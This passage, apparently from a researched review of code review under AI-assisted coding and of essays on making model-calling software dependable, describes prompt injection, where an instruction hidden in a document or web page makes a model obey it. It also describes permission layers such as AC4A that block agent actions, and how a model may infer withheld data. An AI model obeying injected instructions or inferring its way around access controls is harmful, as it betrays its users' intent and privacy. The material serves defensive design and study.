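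For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at one large software company and surveyed 2,590 there in July and August. Among respondents who could compare reviewing before and after AI-assisted coding arrived, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said easier. They reported more often seeing pull requests that were too large and changes that the author could not explain. One interviewee described a fix that passed review and then broke mail viewing for almost everyone. These are self-reports from a single company, and only 9% of those invited gave usable answers, but they closely match what Sarkar and colleagues found on a smaller scale.

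Data from code repositories are more mixed. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues found in 278,790 review conversations that AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code, while another group found that many AI-written pull requests received no review at all. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from all five agents studied were merged faster than those from people, although four of the five attracted more comments. The faster merges may be because agents get smaller and simpler tasks, or because nobody reviewed the code carefully.

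Automated tests can't replace this review. In March, METR (2026) reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't revise their work in response to feedback, so the rejection rate may be lower for current agents that can.

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of respondents said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, while only 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. Stack Overflow adds up every answer that expresses some trust, gets 87%, and calls this a huge increase on 2025. The two surveys are not comparable enough to show how far trust has risen, because the 2025 survey offered different answers. It asked about trust in the accuracy of AI tools, which 46% of respondents distrusted, according to ADTmag's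 *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026).

### AI models as reviewers

The strongest argument that the bottleneck has eased is that AI can now do some of the checking. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 82% of developers had used AI for reviews. Of those asked about its effects, 78% said it had made their reviews better and 68% said it had made their reviews faster. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested also found many of the security flaws in their own code when asked to look for them.

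But 54% of respondents said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that relying on AI had made their own review inadequate. Developers who used AI for reviews were slightly more likely to struggle with the volume, perhaps because overloaded reviewers turn to AI. This does not show that AI review fails to help, since those developers might have struggled even more without it.

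The 2023 warning about models checking themselves still makes sense as a warning against relying on them alone. Developers in the survey most often favoured having the author or an AI tool review a change before a colleague does. This first review removes simple errors and leaves the colleague to consider whether the change is a good idea. Most respondents (71%) said their reviews had already shifted towards questions of design and intent.

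Those questions are harder to hand over to an AI. An AI reviewer would very likely flag the median function's handling of even-length lists as a mistake. But sometimes people want the larger of the two middle values, and Python's standard library has a separate function for it. If the programmer needed that value, the original code was right and the reviewer's correction would introduce a bug.

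## Essays on making software that calls AI models dependable

In four essays from 2024 and 2025, Zorn and various co-authors discuss AI software, their term for programs that call a language model while they run. Programmers can check code written by an AI assistant before anyone uses it, but a model called by a running program produces new output each time, often with nobody there to check it. The dependability of AI software is therefore a separate question from the correctness of AI-written code. A code assistant raises both questions, because it calls a model and the code it produces also needs checking.

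### What AI software gives up

In April 2024, on the blog Computer Architecture Today, Berger and Zorn argued that AI software lacks guarantees that researchers spent decades building into conventional software. Their main example is prompt injection. When a program asks a model to summarise a document, it sends its instruction and the document together as one text, the prompt. If someone has hidden an instruction in the document to praise a certain product, the model may follow it, because it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data.

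Ordinary computers have faced a similar attack, in which an attacker could use a buffer overflow to put machine code where a program expected data, then make the processor run it. Modern processors can mark a region of memory as data only and block the execution of anything stored there. Language models have no equivalent protection. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions hidden in a document, but cannot guarantee that it never will.

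Berger and Zorn propose new layers of software around the model. At the bottom, an inference engine runs the model, which produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Above it, an "AI controller" limits which tokens the model may produce, much as an operating system stops ordinary programs from using certain instructions. A "prompt runtime" above the controller assembles the prompt, adds any documents the task needs, and parses and checks the reply. The prompt is the top layer.

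The controller can enforce some rules exactly. If the output must be a list of whole numbers in square brackets and the model has written "[3", the controller can allow another digit, a comma or a closing bracket and block every letter. In the same way, it can guarantee that output is valid JSON, a common format for structured data, or that a quotation appears word for word in the source document.

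Specifying what the output should mean is much harder. Berger and Zorn imagine a program that takes a research paper and the name of an organisation and lists five people there who would want to read the paper. In a chat, the user can spot a bad suggestion, but having to check every list defeats the purpose of automating the task. A controller could ensure that the program returns five names from a staff directory, but not that those people would be interested.

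The essay also calls for standard interfaces between the layers. Programs written for the x86 or ARM instruction sets have kept working for decades while the hardware changed. Berger and Zorn suggest a standard way for software to control a model token by token, so that developers could replace the model without rebuilding everything around it. The comparison with instruction sets is only partly convincing, because an instruction set defines what each instruction does, while two models can respond differently to the same prompt through the same interface.

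### Treating prompts as programs

That difference is central to the second essay, *Prompts are Programs* (Guy, de Halleux and colleagues, 2024), which Zorn co-wrote. It focuses on the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer writes and the software combines with each user's input. One example prompt asks for the part of speech of a given word in a sentence. Like a function in a program, the prompt describes an input, an operation and an output, so the essay argues that developers should test, debug and maintain prompts like other code.

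Existing tools do not transfer easily. The same prompt can give different results on two runs with the same model, and changing the model can change the results even if the prompt stays the same. Guy and colleagues therefore expect developers to keep adjusting prompts as models change, and call for tools that test and optimise a prompt together with a particular model. They suggest that one prompt might need versions for several models, just as some Apple programs contain versions for several kinds of processor.

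They also want researchers to study how prompts should describe the tools available to a model, how to help non-programmers write reusable prompts, and how to predict what happens when software links several prompts together. The essay sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

### Testing when several answers are right

The third essay, from March 2025, explains why testing changes when several outputs can be correct. A test of a median function can compare the result with the one right answer. Many different summaries of a text would be acceptable, so a test of a summariser can only check for properties that every good summary should have, such as staying under a word limit.

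PromptPex, a tool that Zorn helped develop, generates tests of this kind automatically. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract a description of valid inputs and a list of rules for the output from a prompt (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, *PromptPex*, 2025). For the part-of-speech prompt, one rule is that the output must contain only the tag, such as "NN" for a noun. PromptPex then writes the opposite of each rule, for instance that the output must also give the name of the part of speech.

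PromptPex generates test inputs from both the rules and their opposites, but keeps them within the description of valid inputs. The opposites help it find inputs that might cause a model to break a rule. One such test involves the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb, so a model might return two tags. PromptPex runs the tests on several models and uses GPT-4o to check whether each output obeys the original prompt.

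Sharma and colleagues used eight prompts and four models to compare PromptPex with a simpler method, asking GPT-4o directly for good tests. The table shows the average percentage of tests that produced output breaking the prompt's requirements. A higher figure means the tests found more problems.

| Model tested | PromptPex | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 1% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 13% | 11% |
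| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 28% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 51% | 50% |

PromptPex's average advantage is 5.5 percentage points, but it varies widely. PromptPex found more failures in 18 of the 32 combinations of prompt and model, and fewer in seven. Leaving out one prompt, which extracts names and topics from a text, cuts the average advantage to about three points. The opposite rules seem more clearly useful, since tests based on them caused 8.5 percentage points more failures than tests based on the original rules.

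These tests check whether an output follows the prompt, not whether it is correct. The checker does not receive the input, so a model that labels a noun as a verb passes as long as it returns only a tag from the list. GPT-4o also writes the tests and judges the results, and Sharma and colleagues warn that its biases could affect both. If it wrongly reports a failure, the test seems more effective at finding failures than it is. Each test ran only once per model, so the results do not show how often the same input passes on one run and fails on the next. All four models are now old, and current ones probably break simple formatting rules less often.

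The extracted rules can reveal problems in a prompt before anyone runs a test. One prompt for generating art descriptions set an 80-word limit without making clear whether it applied to the user's text or the model's. The ambiguity showed up in the rules, so a developer could fix the prompt.

### A checking layer between the model and its tools

Testing can find failures but cannot rule them out, and failures can do more harm when a model can spend money or delete files. In *AI Models Need a Virtual Machine*, published on the blog PL Perspectives in August 2025, Zorn and six co-authors propose a standard layer of software between a model and everything it can affect. They draw on the example of the Java Virtual Machine, which checks Java programs and restricts what they can do so that people can run code from elsewhere with more confidence.

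They illustrate the idea with a request to book a flight:

1. The user types "Book my flight" into the application.
2. The virtual machine sends the request to the model. In practice, it would also add the system prompt and the earlier conversation.
3. The model replies that it wants to use the booking tool, in a format that both sides understand.
4. The virtual machine checks whether the booking tool is on the list of allowed tools.
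5. If it is, the virtual machine calls the tool.

The model can request any tool, but only the virtual machine can call one. So the fourth step works even if the model has made a mistake or followed an instruction hidden in a web page, as long as the list is correct and the model has no other way to use the tool. This step does not stop the model from using the booking tool to buy the wrong ticket. To prevent that, the layer would also have to check the details of the call.

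The essay cites two projects that control more than which tool an agent chooses. FIDES, from Microsoft Research, labels data by how confidential and trustworthy it is, then tracks the labels as an agent works, so that untrusted text cannot influence sensitive actions. It can also use a separate, quarantined model to summarise restricted data. AC4A, short for "Access Control for Agents", arranges data and tools in hierarchies, like files in folders, and blocks anything the user has not permitted.

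AC4A was still an unpublished manuscript when the essay appeared. Sharma and Grossman (2026) have since described it in full in *AC4A*. Both also worked on the virtual machine essay, but Zorn is not an author of the AC4A paper. Each AC4A permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. The application's developer supplies code that works out which permissions each request needs, and AC4A allows the request only if the user has granted them all.

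Their demonstration also involves booking a flight, with an agent that uses Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The agent began with no permissions, so AC4A blocked its first attempt to read the calendar. Once it had permission to read June's events, it still could not read July's or add an event in June. With permission to view flights, it could search but not book. The user then allowed it to book one particular flight, which it did, but AC4A blocked its attempt to read the user's credit card details until the user allowed that too. The same permissions worked for an agent using a web browser, because AC4A covered up the parts of each page that the agent was not allowed to see or use.

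This shows that the mechanism works in these cases, but not how often it would stop a real attack or interfere with useful work. Sharma and Grossman set up the forbidden requests themselves and report no success rates. Someone also has to write and maintain the code that matches requests to permissions, and AC4A cannot detect errors in it. Permissions last until the user removes them, so an agent allowed to change one calendar event could later delete another on the same day. AC4A also cannot yet express a rule such as "spend no more than $200" directly.

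Blocking access to data may not keep it secret either. Barke and colleagues admit in the virtual machine essay that a model denied one piece of information might infer it from other data it gathers. Sharma and Grossman give an example of a simple inference. Even when AC4A enforces its permissions correctly, an agent that can read only this week's calendar may see a meeting marked "weekly" and conclude that it will happen next week too.

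### Whether several models are more reliable than one

Permissions limit what a model can do but do not make its answers more accurate. To improve accuracy, Berger and Zorn suggested in 2024 using statistical methods and several models, each perhaps checking a different aspect of correctness. They cited Automan, an earlier project that had crowds of people perform tasks ordinary software could not, even though their answers were inconsistent.

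The simplest way to combine models is to let them vote. Suppose three models each answer correctly 87.5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that at least two are right is then 95.7%, the same as for three of DieHard's randomised copies in a heap that is 7/8 free. But if all three models make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 87.5% of the time, no better than one model. Models from different companies may share training data and methods, so developers cannot assume the models' mistakes are independent.

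Their mistakes do overlap heavily. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied multiple-choice answers from two large collections of models. When two models in the first collection, of 71 models, both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second collection, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

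Newer models show the same problem when they judge other models' answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means identical errors. The correlation was 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models, so choosing different companies gave no advantage. Pairing a leading model with an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download, reduced the correlation to 0.07. However, the most independent group of models did not always give the most accurate vote.

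A standard formula converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent votes. For n judges with an average correlation of r, that number is n / [1 + (n − 1)r]. Six judges with a correlation of 0.44, the average for the six leading models in that study, are worth about 1.9 votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result, with nine judges worth about 2.2. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped.

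Voting can even do worse than choosing one good model. In a test on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always pick the correct answer. Shared errors may not be the only reason, because counting every model equally also lets weaker models outvote the best one.

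The results for computer programs are more encouraging. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. On average, 88% of individual programs passed every test, compared with 91% of groups of five that voted on each output. This gain was 44% of what they would expect if the programs failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the gain was less than 30% of what they would expect.

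In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people each wrote a version of the same missile-defence program. This time, AI agents wrote 48 versions that passed an initial check. At least two versions failed on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Even so, voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. A few poor programs probably caused many of the failures, and two good programs can outvote a poor one.

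Voting can therefore help, but assuming that the models are independent would overstate its benefit. Voting also requires answers that software can compare. Two good summaries may have almost no sentences in common, so a program would need a model to judge between them, and model judges share errors too. These studies do not test the other part of Berger and Zorn's suggestion, in which different models check different things. For example, a model that only compares quotations with their sources might catch mistakes that a vote would miss.

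### Whether AI software needs a different standard

Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, see less difference from earlier software. They cite Berger and Zorn's essay and agree that making language models as predictable and reliable as plain old software will take considerable work. But they argue that software engineers already know how to deal with many of the difficulties. Few people read the code inside the components they use, online services change without warning, and any system that includes people or physical machinery can behave unpredictably. Engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts by adding backups and checks.

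Kang and Shaw also question how much the old guarantees covered. As with the median function, a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. They cite a Lufthansa aircraft that overran a runway in Warsaw in 1993, killing two people. Its software used wheel speed to determine whether the plane was on the ground, but the wheels aquaplaned on the wet runway. The accident would have happened even if the program had met its specification perfectly.

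They propose judging software by its fitness for purpose. They think formal specifications and proofs are worth the effort when a failure would do serious harm and nobody is watching. They would accept more errors when failures matter little and a person checks the results. By that standard, the program that suggests readers for a paper could be useful despite some bad suggestions, as long as someone looks at the list before sending anything.

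A program that books flights without asking needs stricter controls. A user can specify exactly which flight it may book without anyone having to define the best flight, and a permission system can enforce that choice whatever the model produces.
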